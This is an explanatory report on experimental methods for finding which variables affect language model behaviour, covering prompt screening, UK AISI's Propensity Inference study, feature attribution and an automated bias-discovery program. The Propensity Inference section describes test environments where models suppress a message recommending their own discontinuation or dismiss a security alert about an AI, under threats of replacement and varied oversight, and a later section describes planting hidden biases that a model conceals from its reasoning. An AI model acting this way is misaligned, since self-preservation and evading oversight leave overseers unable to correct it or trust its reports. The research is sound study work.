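In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) screened 15 instructions that people commonly add to a math question, such as "Think through this step by step", to find out which ones help. They put exactly three instructions in each prompt, because an ordinary fractional design would have included about half of the 15, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably when there are many. This left 455 possible prompts, of which they tested 21. They used a search program to choose the 21 so that each instruction appeared about equally often and no pair appeared together much more often than any other.

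The researchers tested each prompt on the same 200 grade-school math problems, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They built three versions of their design, tuned to different guesses about how many instructions would matter. All three identified the same two instructions as harmful, one to define variables and set up equations and the other to organize the information in a table. Two versions also suggested that thinking step by step and solving each part separately helped. In the third, no instruction passed both of the researchers' statistical checks.

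Xie and colleagues then tested the rankings on new problems, where the model scored about 83% with none of the instructions. For eight of the nine designs they compared, a prompt with the three worst-ranked instructions lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The best-ranked instructions produced no gain for six of the nine designs, and the largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. A randomly chosen set of 21 prompts led to a gain of 1.1 points, the same as one of the tuned designs. They attribute that to luck, because the random design gave much less precise estimates.

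The experiment therefore found instructions to avoid but no clear improvements, perhaps because the model was already doing well. It also provided little information about interactions, because each prompt contained only three pairs of instructions, so the 21 prompts covered at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs.

### Twelve variables in *Propensity Inference*

A much larger experiment comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues asked what makes language models act against their users' or operators' intentions. They call this unsanctioned behavior. In one of their 11 test environments, the model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it works as a spam filter and can dismiss a security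 alert about an AI system.

The researchers chose 12 variables, mostly from earlier work. They call six of them strategic because, according to theories of AI misalignment, a model pursuing its own goals should respond to them.

| Variable | What changes | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the model's instructions state a goal | 2 |
| Goal conflict | Whether that goal clashes with what the humans want | 2 |
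| Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, something milder or nothing | 3 |
| Oversight | Whether someone will review the model's actions | 2 |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything | 2 |
| Reasoning privacy | What the model reads about who can see its reasoning | 8 |
| **Non-strategic** | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the instructions forbid acting against human wishes | 5 |
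| Independence instruction | Whether the model should act alone or consult people | 5 |
| Reasoning instruction | How the model should think about the task | 6 |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material there is | 2 |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 |
| Reasoning tag | The label that marks the model's written reasoning | 8 |

These levels can be combined in more than seven million ways. For every run, Järviniemi and colleagues picked the level of each variable at random, independently of the others, instead of choosing a balanced fraction of the combinations. This makes the variables uncorrelated on average, so that, for example, runs with a threat have about the same mix of dates, tags and instructions as runs without one. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, and another language model judged whether each run contained the unsanctioned action.

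To estimate the effects, they used a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂)))

Here *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the levels of the 12 variables in a run, and *b* sets the baseline rate for a particular model and environment. The regression estimates a number *c* for each level of each variable. Raising *c* by 0.69 doubles the odds of the unsanctioned action, which would raise a 5% rate to 9.5%, or a 50% rate to 67%. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

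The formula adds up the 12 contributions and has no terms for interactions. If we fitted a formula like this to the loan screener, it would give formality a single effect, even though formal writing multiplies the odds of approval by 1.4 when debt is low and by 4.9 when debt is high. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether efficacy mattered more under some conditions, such as when the model had a stated goal or nobody was checking its actions, and found nothing significant. They didn't look for other interactions, which they expected to be smaller than the main effects and harder to measure.

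Goal instructions, goal conflict, anti-misalignment instructions and independence instructions had the largest effects. According to UK AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal or a goal conflict changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5.

The researchers also compared how much the six strategic and six non-strategic variables improved the regression's predictions. They measured the improvement from adding the strategic variables alone and from adding them to the non-strategic ones, then divided the average of the two by the improvement from all 12. The strategic variables accounted for slightly more than half of the total improvement, and for 30% to 70% of it in most of the 17 models with enough data. UK AISI acknowledges that a different choice of variables might have produced a different split.

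### How well did the researchers guess?

The researchers expected one level of each strategic variable and each instruction to increase unsanctioned behavior. Goal instructions and goal conflict changed behavior in the expected direction in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect, counting each model in each environment as a case. Direct instructions about how to behave were also fairly consistent. Threats and reasoning privacy were less predictable, and oversight and efficacy were even less so.

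Some of the other variables had effects that were hard to guess. Extra filler, for example, made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, while it hardly affected Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. A tester who tried filler on only one developer's models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another's, and averaging over all the models would hide much of the effect.

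Reasoning tags had almost no effect, although some researchers had suspected that one tag, common in published alignment tests, changes how models act. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this tag had a small effect in the most capable quarter of their models.

This suggests that testers can guess quite well about variables that are explicit goals or instructions, and less well about background details. But the 92% covers only two variables that were already on the list, so it doesn't measure how many relevant variables the researchers failed to think of.

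Another of their analyses comes closer to answering that question. For a few pairs of models and environments, they ran some of the same configurations 30 times each to estimate how predictable the behavior would be to someone who knew everything about the configuration. The regression captured only about half of that predictability on average, even after they added variables specific to each environment, and the 12 main variables alone often captured much less. These estimates are rough, and one came out above 100%. Some of the shortfall may come from interactions, but in at least one case the researchers suspected an unmodeled variable. In that case, the program picked transcripts at random for the model to review, and which transcripts the model got seemed to have a large effect.

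The variables specific to a single environment differed in how much they mattered. Rewording the user's request had almost no effect, but changing whether the security alert in the spam-filter environment sounded theatrical had a large one. A tester who varied only the 12 variables on the general list would have missed this effect.

### How a search for bad behavior can create a false cause

In the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' environments, the models usually did nothing wrong, so the researchers had to change the environments until unsanctioned behavior appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to choose what to study and then to test it.

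Suppose a tester suspects that threats make a model misbehave. The tester writes a scenario with a threat, rewrites it until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees the misbehavior fall. The threat looks like the cause, but it may have had no effect in general. Imagine four wordings with these true rates of misbehavior:

| Wording | With threat | Without threat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
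| 1 | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 1% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| All four | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Averaged over the wordings, the threat makes no difference. But a tester who tries all four wordings with the threat will keep wording 3, remove the threat, and see the rate drop from 16% to 1%. A tester who tries them without the threat will keep wording 1, add the threat, see the rate drop from 12% to 2%, and conclude that threats *reduce* misbehavior. Both drops are due to regression to the mean, because a wording picked for its unusually high rate under one condition tends to have a rate closer to average under another.

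Random variation can have the same effect even if wording makes no difference. Suppose the true rate of misbehavior is always 5% and the tester runs 50 wordings 20 times each. There is a 55% chance that at least one wording will produce misbehavior in four or more runs, an apparent rate of at least 20%. New runs of that wording, with and without the threat, would reveal this error but not the one in the table, where the 16% is real though specific to one wording.

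The researchers took two main precautions. They tested each change to an environment on random combinations of the 12 variables and kept changes that raised the average rate. In the table, this would mean choosing wording 2, where the threat makes little difference. They also picked models at random for these trials to avoid tailoring the environments to one model's weaknesses.

The random combinations weren't evenly balanced, though, because the researchers gave extra weight to conditions they expected to cause unsanctioned behavior so that they would see more of it. Some kind of threat was present in 75% of runs, a goal conflict in 75%, and a goal instruction in 89%. If 75% of trials included a threat, the weighted averages in the table would be 9.25% for wording 2 and 12.25% for wording 3, so the tester would choose wording 3 again. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that uneven sampling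 could bias their estimates in this direction, but they don't consider it a major limitation.

### Limits of the study

Järviniemi and colleagues found it hard to build environments where all 12 variables could change independently and still make sense, and they call this the biggest obstacle to adding more varied environments. Their 11 environments come from six basic scenarios, and only four of the 11 include every variable. Threats, for instance, don't vary in the spam-filter environment or in the three where the model sorts messages for the chief executive.

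The goal-conflict result is also hard to interpret. Much of it comes from an environment where a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a hardware purchase, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable. When the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

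The effects may differ in ordinary use because the researchers designed the environments to provoke unsanctioned behavior. Some models also wrote that they thought they were being tested. Many combinations of model and environment produced no unsanctioned behavior. GPT-5, for example, showed it in only one of the 11 environments, so the study provides little evidence about what influences that model. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the strongest available.

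*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, describes the environments as laborious to build and the design as "rigid and restrictive". It proposes judging future studies by how well they predict a model's behavior in environments that the researchers set aside beforehand. Omitting an important variable from the list could then lead to poor predictions, provided that the variable differed in the new environments.

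## Can feature attribution show which variables to vary?

A tester needs a list of variables before using a covering array or a factorial experiment. Feature attribution instead starts from an input and scores how much each part contributed to one output. If words such as "hey" and "gonna" keep getting large scores when the loan screener rejects people, the tester may realize that casual writing belongs on the list.

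### Three ways to score a word

Occlusion removes one word, or replaces it with a neutral filler, and measures how the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to language models of the time. The score of word *i* in input *x* is

occlusion(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Suppose the screener approves an application in 20% of runs when the text opens with "hey", and in 32% of runs when "hey" is removed. The word's score is then −12 percentage points.

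Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the model. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient of *f* measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. The gradient can be zero even for a word that matters, because the output may already have leveled off. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′, often all zeros, to the real input *x*:

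IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. The scores of all the words add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, compare the parts of an input to members of a project team. To find a word's Shapley value, we start with an empty text, add the words in some order, and measure how much the output changes when that word is added. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the words, over a million for a 20-word text, so programs usually estimate the value from a random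 sample.

### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose the screener rejects any application that contains "hey" or "gonna", and one applicant uses both. Removing either word alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the rejection. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of zero, although they caused the rejection.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do better here. Let *a* be 1 if "hey" is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *b* do the same for "gonna". Then the rejection is *r* = *a* + *b* − *ab*. The gradient for "hey" is 1 − *b*, which falls from 1 at the empty baseline to 0 at the real input, so its average is ½. The Shapley value is also ½, because whichever word is added first causes the rejection, and each word is added first in half of the orders.

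But now suppose the screener rejects only applications that contain both words, so that *r* = *ab*:

| Rule | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Both words are needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores under both rules, even though deleting "hey" reverses the decision under only one of them. A factorial experiment that tests all four combinations of the two words would distinguish the rules.

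Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It applies to any method that has completeness and that scores each feature as if it were alone when features don't interact. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, both qualify. For models as flexible as neural networks, someone with only these scores can't be sure of predicting how the output would respond to a change in a feature any better than by random guessing. In particular, a score of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. The result describes a worst case that strong assumptions about the model can rule out, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest running the model many times on changed inputs once the tester knows which question to ask.

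Casual writing is usually full of redundant cues, since someone who writes "hey" probably also uses contractions and skips capital letters. Occlusion is therefore likely to miss the kind of variable that the bank's tester overlooked. The tester could remove words two at a time, but a 100-word application has 4,950 pairs, and this would still fail if there were three redundant cues. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one of them has no effect, so they all score zero. Some methods look for the smallest part of the input that preserves the output, but *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) found that one of these tends to credit only one of two sufficient cues in an image.

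Other methods also perform worse when the evidence is spread thinly over many words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the existing methods it tested did much worse on film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, though the paper's own new method held up better.

### From scores to a test

The scores for one application don't amount to a variable. To get from scores to a test, the tester would:

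1. score the words in many applications;
2. look for what the high-scoring words have in common and name it, for example "casual writing";
3. write edits that change this property;
4. check that the edits preserve the facts;
5. run the screener on the original and edited versions and compare the results.

Attribution scores are hard to combine across inputs. Adding up each word's scores favors common words, and *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that a word like "the" can accumulate enough noise to rank near the top. Averaging can instead favor rare words, because a word that occurs only a few times can get a high average by chance.

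In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts in classifiers built on BERT. They scored each word by its average attention, the weight the model gives it when combining information, with a penalty for rare words. Integrated gradients worked about as well. In film reviews, most of the top words, such as "terrific", ought to matter. To find the shortcuts, they looked for words that scored high in film reviews but low in restaurant reviews, as "Spielberg" might. Then they replaced each remaining candidate with synonyms and kept it only if the classifier's accuracy changed enough.

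Three people judged each word in context, and a word counted as a shortcut if it didn't really determine the sentiment. Among the top 50 words for film reviews, 2% were shortcuts after scoring alone, 4% after the comparison with restaurant reviews, and 32% after the synonym test. For kitchen products, 78% were shortcuts after scoring alone, and many of those were brand names such as Cuisinart and Pyrex. How well attribution alone finds shortcuts therefore depends heavily on the data, and for film reviews nearly all the improvement came from editing the text and retesting.

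### Does attribution lead to more failures?

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, August 2026) tested whether feature attribution can show which variables to vary. It used metamorphic testing, which compares a model's outputs on related inputs so that the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each one. For example, if an edit preserves the meaning of a text, the model's label for it should stay the same.

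Chen and Besenk fine-tuned four small model setups for each of three tasks: labeling film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news stories into four topics, and sorting software reports from GitHub into bugs, enhancement requests and questions. The setups were DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one that picks a category directly and one that writes the category as text.

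They compared 20 configurations, pairing four ways to choose words with five ways to edit the text. They chose words by integrated gradients, occlusion or attention, or at random. Two of the edits used a language model, one to weaken or remove the chosen word and the other to work a distracting word into the text. The other three mechanically deleted the word, put a distracting word at the start, or inserted one at a random place. A failure counted as verified if the edit changed the model's label and passed two automatic checks, one for meaning and one for natural wording.

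Occlusion was the most consistent of the three attribution methods, so Chen and Besenk used it for their main comparison. Their headline result is that explanation-guided testing produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler strategies. This figure seems to be the average rate for the two language-model edits with occlusion (3.70%) divided by the average for the three mechanical edits (1.61%). It therefore combines two changes, a better choice of words and better-written edits. Separate comparisons show how much each contributed:

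| Change in method | Verified failures before | Verified failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion instead of random choice, when a language model weakens or removes the word | 3.91% | 4.63% |
| Occlusion instead of random choice, when a language model inserts a word | 2.67% | 2.76% (not significant) |
| A language model weakens or removes the word, instead of simple deletion | 1.48% | 4.27% |

Choosing words by occlusion raised the rate by about 18% in the first comparison. The gain is small but looks real, since it appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model setup and dataset. Having a language model rewrite the text nearly tripled the rate, so most of the headline improvement probably doesn't come from attribution.

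The automatic checks made an even bigger difference. When Chen and Besenk deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews, DistilBERT's label changed 17.57% of the time, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the label and passed the checks. The highest-scoring word is often one like "boring" or "superb", and the review may not express the same opinion without it. Attribution leads testers to words that *should* affect the output, which are the hardest to edit without changing the right answer.

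The check that edits preserved meaning was also lenient. Another model estimated the probability that each version implied the other, and an edit could pass if both estimates were above 8%. One of the paper's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit scored 65%, but a model would arguably be right to change its label from positive to negative.

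Human judges looked at 383 edits and agreed that the correct label was unchanged for 94.7% of those that passed the check for meaning. That figure covers all accepted edits, including the large majority that didn't change the model's label. An edit that changes the meaning is more likely to change the model's label as well. Fewer than 5% of edits counted as failures on average, so the roughly 5% of accepted edits that were invalid could make up a considerable share of the failures. Chen and Besenk treat the failures as candidates, not as confirmed errors.

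The judges rated 74.1% of the language model's word-weakening edits as both fluent and faithful to the original label, compared with 19.3% of deletions and 8.6% of random insertions. The mechanical edits were faster, taking about 0.22 seconds each compared with 4.71 for the language model's, but a tester would have to discard most of them.

Reading the failures also revealed specific shortcuts. BART-large often misclassified a GitHub report when the word "bug" or "question" was removed, even if the remaining text contained an error message or an obvious question. News classifiers relied on the names of companies and news agencies. For example, removing "(AFP)" from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. A tester could add "names a news agency" to the list of variables and measure its effect in a factorial experiment.

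### How reliable are the scores?

Researchers can check an attribution method by planting a shortcut in a model, so that they know which words should score highest. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with BERT and an older type of network in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). Some of the most popular methods, in their usual settings, did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method considered too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT.

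One difficulty is that every score depends on a baseline, the alternative input used for comparison. In the example where either word is enough, integrated gradients gave "hey" and "gonna" ½ each because the baseline contained neither. If the baseline already contains "gonna", both words score zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of reasonable-sounding requirements single out integrated gradients as the right method, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path from the baseline in advance.

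Removing or masking words also produces strange text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a dilemma in choosing between gradients and masking. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of changing a whole word. Masking changes the whole word, but the model may never have been trained on masked text, so the mask itself could be what changes the output.

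This second problem seems to be worse for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions in general, as chatbots are. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, with a version fine-tuned for each classification task. They masked high-scoring words in film reviews and measured what share of the masked reviews were less probable under the model than 99% of real reviews. The share was 93 to 99% for the instruction-tuned version and under 1% for the fine-tuned one.

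To avoid this problem, they had another language model fill the gaps with fluent text that favored a different label. They then measured how much of a review they had to mask before Gemma's label changed, up to a limit of half. Good scores should make this share small, because the editing model then replaces the words that matter to the label. With one editing model, the best scores for the fine-tuned version required masking 33.4% of the review, compared with 44.6% for random scores. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 40.8% and 44.8%. On news stories, no method consistently beat random scores for the instruction-tuned version.

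Later work hasn't removed the doubt. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested two more instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They first had to correct an existing test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and then measures how well the model's output is preserved. On film reviews, random scores did better on this test than integrated gradients (0.132 against 0.089), but only because they kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18.

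When Huang and Chan kept the same share of words for every method, no method was clearly best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. This could mean that the methods rank the top words badly, or that the models need a lot of context to do the task. The main experiments in both studies used small models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

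### Open-ended answers

So far, the output has been a label or a probability, but many testers want to examine free-form answers, often from a model they can access only by sending it text.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences of a prompt by deleting random subsets of them and measuring how likely the model is to give its original answer. It then fits a formula that predicts the log odds of that answer as the sum of a contribution from each remaining sentence. This is a screening experiment in which each sentence is a two-level variable, present or absent. Because ContextCite assumes that few sentences matter, 32 runs could cover a text of 98 sentences in one example. The method needs the probability of the original answer, which not every provider reveals.

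*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It replaces a word with one that has a similar embedding, collects many answers to both versions of the prompt, and checks whether answers to the two versions differ in meaning more than repeated answers to the original do. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. But the method could easily miss the effect of formality, because it might replace "hey" with "hi", which is just as casual.

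Vitale and colleagues score larger units, such as a single requirement in a programming task, by comparing the model's answers with and without them. When they added irrelevant material that didn't change the answers, their method correctly scored it close to zero. The 37 professional programmers surveyed generally found the scores useful for judging a model's output.

Free-form answers also create another version of the two-cue problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences behind a generated biography has a limited effect, because models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. A sentence can therefore score low even if the model would normally use it.

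### Variables that aren't words

All these methods score only what is present in the input. If every test application is formal, there are no casual words to score. Length and the order of the facts are properties of the whole text, and a missing detail isn't in the text at all. A tester may be able to recognize casual writing from a list of high-scoring words, but only if the inputs contain such words and the scores are good enough to bring them to the top. (Some researchers look for units that correspond to broader properties, for instance with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units out of many.)

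Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three irrelevant clues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the tester knew about the clue and examined images that contained it, attribution could confirm that a classifier relied on the tag or the stripes. It was less effective for the blur, which is probably the most similar of the three to a casual tone. On ordinary images without the clue, attribution could not reliably distinguish classifiers that relied on it from classifiers that didn't. It also sometimes highlighted clues that a classifier didn't use.

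The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw explanations of the classifier's predictions, produced by attribution or one of two other methods. None of the three methods helped participants detect that the classifier relied on an irrelevant clue unless the researchers had mentioned that such clues were possible. Even then, only one method helped, which measures a classifier's dependence on concepts the user has already named, and it worked only for visible clues.

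## Can a language model propose variables that testers missed?

With feature attribution, a person has to look through high-scoring words and work out what they have in common. A tester can instead give a language model sample inputs and ask which of their properties might affect the target model's decisions. The most developed example is *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the study with the rejected vacation loan. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues built a program that proposes variables, writes counterfactual pairs for each one and tests them. They ran it on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and one of the variables it found in the loan task was formality.

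### From 30 applications to a list of variables

The loan task uses 2,500 synthetic applications. The program computes an embedding for each one and uses these to group the applications into ten clusters of similar texts. It picks three applications from each cluster and gives these 30 to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The prompt asks o3 which properties might influence a biased human evaluator, with special attention to those that shouldn't matter. To avoid circular analysis, o3 receives none of the target model's decisions.

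For each variable, o3 also writes an instruction for adding the property to an application and another for removing it. A cheaper model then follows these instructions to write two versions of each application. In the loan task, o3 made 256 proposals, and 191 remained after the program removed duplicates.

The program then discards variables whose edits are confounded. Another model, GPT-5.2, reads up to 100 pairs for each variable and rates from 1 to 5 how cleanly each pair isolates it. The program keeps a variable only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5. Over the three tasks, this check removed 235 of 556 variables, or 42%. It removed 65% of the variables for hiring, where resumes are hard to edit cleanly, and 20% for loans.

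Resume length and school prestige were among the variables that failed. To shorten a resume, the editing model cut each job description to a sentence, which also removed the applicant's accomplishments. Replacing Harvard with a community college often also replaced a bachelor's degree with a lower one. Length and prestige may well affect hiring decisions, but the program had no reliable way to vary either one alone.

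Some confounded pairs probably get through. A person rated 75 pairs and came within one point of GPT-5.2's rating on 80% of them. Even the published example of formality changes other details too. The casual applicant wants a vacation to relax and have a good time, while the formal one calls the vacation "much-needed" and mentions family. Either detail could have affected the decision.

### Counting the decisions that change

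The target model decides once on each version of an application. The program then applies McNemar's test, which ignores all pairs where the two decisions are the same. Let *b* be the number of pairs where the model approves only the version with the property, and *c* the number where it approves only the version without it. If the property has no effect, random variation should produce changes in both directions about equally often. The test measures how far the results depart from that:

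χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

One example is the effect of religion on loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Each application had two versions, one giving the applicant a majority religion and the other a minority religion. The model approved the minority version 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷). The published example lists 2,500 pairs.

We can reconstruct the approximate counts from these figures. A difference of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs is a net difference of about 92 decisions. The p-value corresponds to a χ² of about 24, so the decision changed in roughly 92² / 24, or 350, pairs. About 221 of those changes favored the minority religion and 129 favored the majority religion.

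The real counts may be smaller, because the results tables mark this test as having stopped early and the confidence interval fits about 1,490 pairs better than 2,500. With 1,490 pairs, about 125 decisions would have changed, 90 in one direction and 35 in the other, for a net difference of about 55. With either number of pairs, many decisions changed in the opposite direction to the overall effect, so a single pair with different outcomes is weak evidence that religion matters.

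### Testing many variables at once

Claude Sonnet 4 had 84 variables to test in the loan task. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about four would seem to matter by chance even if none did. The program therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of variables, here 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. This limits the chance of any false positives to 5% for each model and task.

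Testing is expensive, so the program starts with 200 applications and adds more in stages. Checking the results at every stage gives chance more opportunities to produce a false positive, so the early thresholds have to be stricter. The program sets them with the O'Brien–Fleming method:

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*))

Here *t* is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the cutoff for the final threshold (about 3.43 for a threshold of 0.0006). After 60% of the applications, the p-value has to be below about 0.000009, and the p-value for religion is well below that.

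Once at least 25 decisions have changed, the program also simulates the rest of the test and drops the variable if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%. Together, the two early-stopping rules cut the cost by about a third.

These precautions make the test likely to miss small effects. With 1,600 pairs, a 20% rate of changed decisions and a threshold of 0.001, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. The researchers also retested nine hiring variables on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, using every resume and no early stopping. The five variables that had not been significant in the earlier runs had a larger average effect (2.0 points) than the four that had been (1.6 points). A variable that fails the test may therefore still be relevant.

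### Why look for influences the model doesn't mention?

The target models write out their reasoning before they decide. If a model rejects an applicant and gives casual writing as a reason, someone who reads the reasoning can notice the problem. The researchers wanted to find influences that such a reader would miss.

The program therefore removes a variable if the model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses or in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed pairs. In the published example, the model treated the same ratio of debt to income as a serious concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

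Other work suggests that a model's stated reasoning only partly reflects what influences its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) scored bias in the reasoning and in the answers of five language models. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.6 in most cases.

But this filter makes the program less useful for finding every relevant feature, because it excludes the largest effects. The influences the program reported ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points. In hiring, the filter excluded a 20-point preference for applicants who lived nearby and an 18-point preference for those who seemed willing to learn, because the models gave these as reasons. It also excluded good English, which raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. A tester can avoid these omissions by recording whether the model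 mentions a variable, rather than discarding the variables it mentions.

The filter can also exclude variables that it should keep. Another language model decides whether the reasoning cites a variable, and its decisions matched those of human judges on 84% of 100 samples. Under the study's definition, dismissing a property as irrelevant still counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background then affects the model's decision anyway, the program may discard the variable, even though the reasoning would mislead a reader.

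### What the program found

The researchers found 52 significant influences in seven models that the models' reasoning mostly left out. Some of the 52 come from testing the same thing in different ways, such as by changing an applicant's pronouns or first name.

| Variable | Task | Models affected | Size of effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Gender | Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
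| Gender | Admissions | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Race or ethnicity | Loans | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Race or ethnicity | Admissions | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Religion | Loans | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Spanish ability | Hiring | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| English proficiency | Loans | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formality | Loans | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |

All the gender effects favored women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favored minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias, but they didn't test this. For 17 of the 52 findings, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero. That doesn't necessarily contradict McNemar's test, because the interval method treats the two versions as separate samples, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be for paired data.

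Earlier manual audits had already found gender and race effects. The effects of Spanish ability, English proficiency and formality are new, so they are the best evidence that a language model can propose variables that testers missed. They don't seem to apply everywhere, though, since formality had no significant effect when tested in hiring, and Spanish ability had none in loans.

The models may also be responding to something other than Spanish ability itself. In a follow-up, the researchers described applicants as fluent in French, German, Mandarin or Spanish and tested four models on 200 resumes per language. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models may respond partly to an ethnic association, although none of the results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A tester who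 varies a proposed variable can therefore find a real effect but misidentify its cause.

The seven target models date from 2025, so these figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models might have different biases and might be better than o3 at proposing variables.

### Does it find biases that are known to be there?

To check the program, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 variables, they told the model to approve applicants at one level and reject those at the other. They tested both directions, and told the model to hide the bias from its reasoning in half of the cases and state it openly in the rest, for a total of 80 cases.

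The program detected 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and correctly identified the direction of each one it detected. It missed the other six because it misclassified the variable as cited in the model's reasoning. It correctly filtered out all 40 overt biases.

However, the 20 variables came from the program's own list of proposals, so the 85% measures how well it confirms a variable it has already proposed, not how often it proposes the right one. Planted instructions to always approve or always reject are also much easier to detect than a three-point shift.

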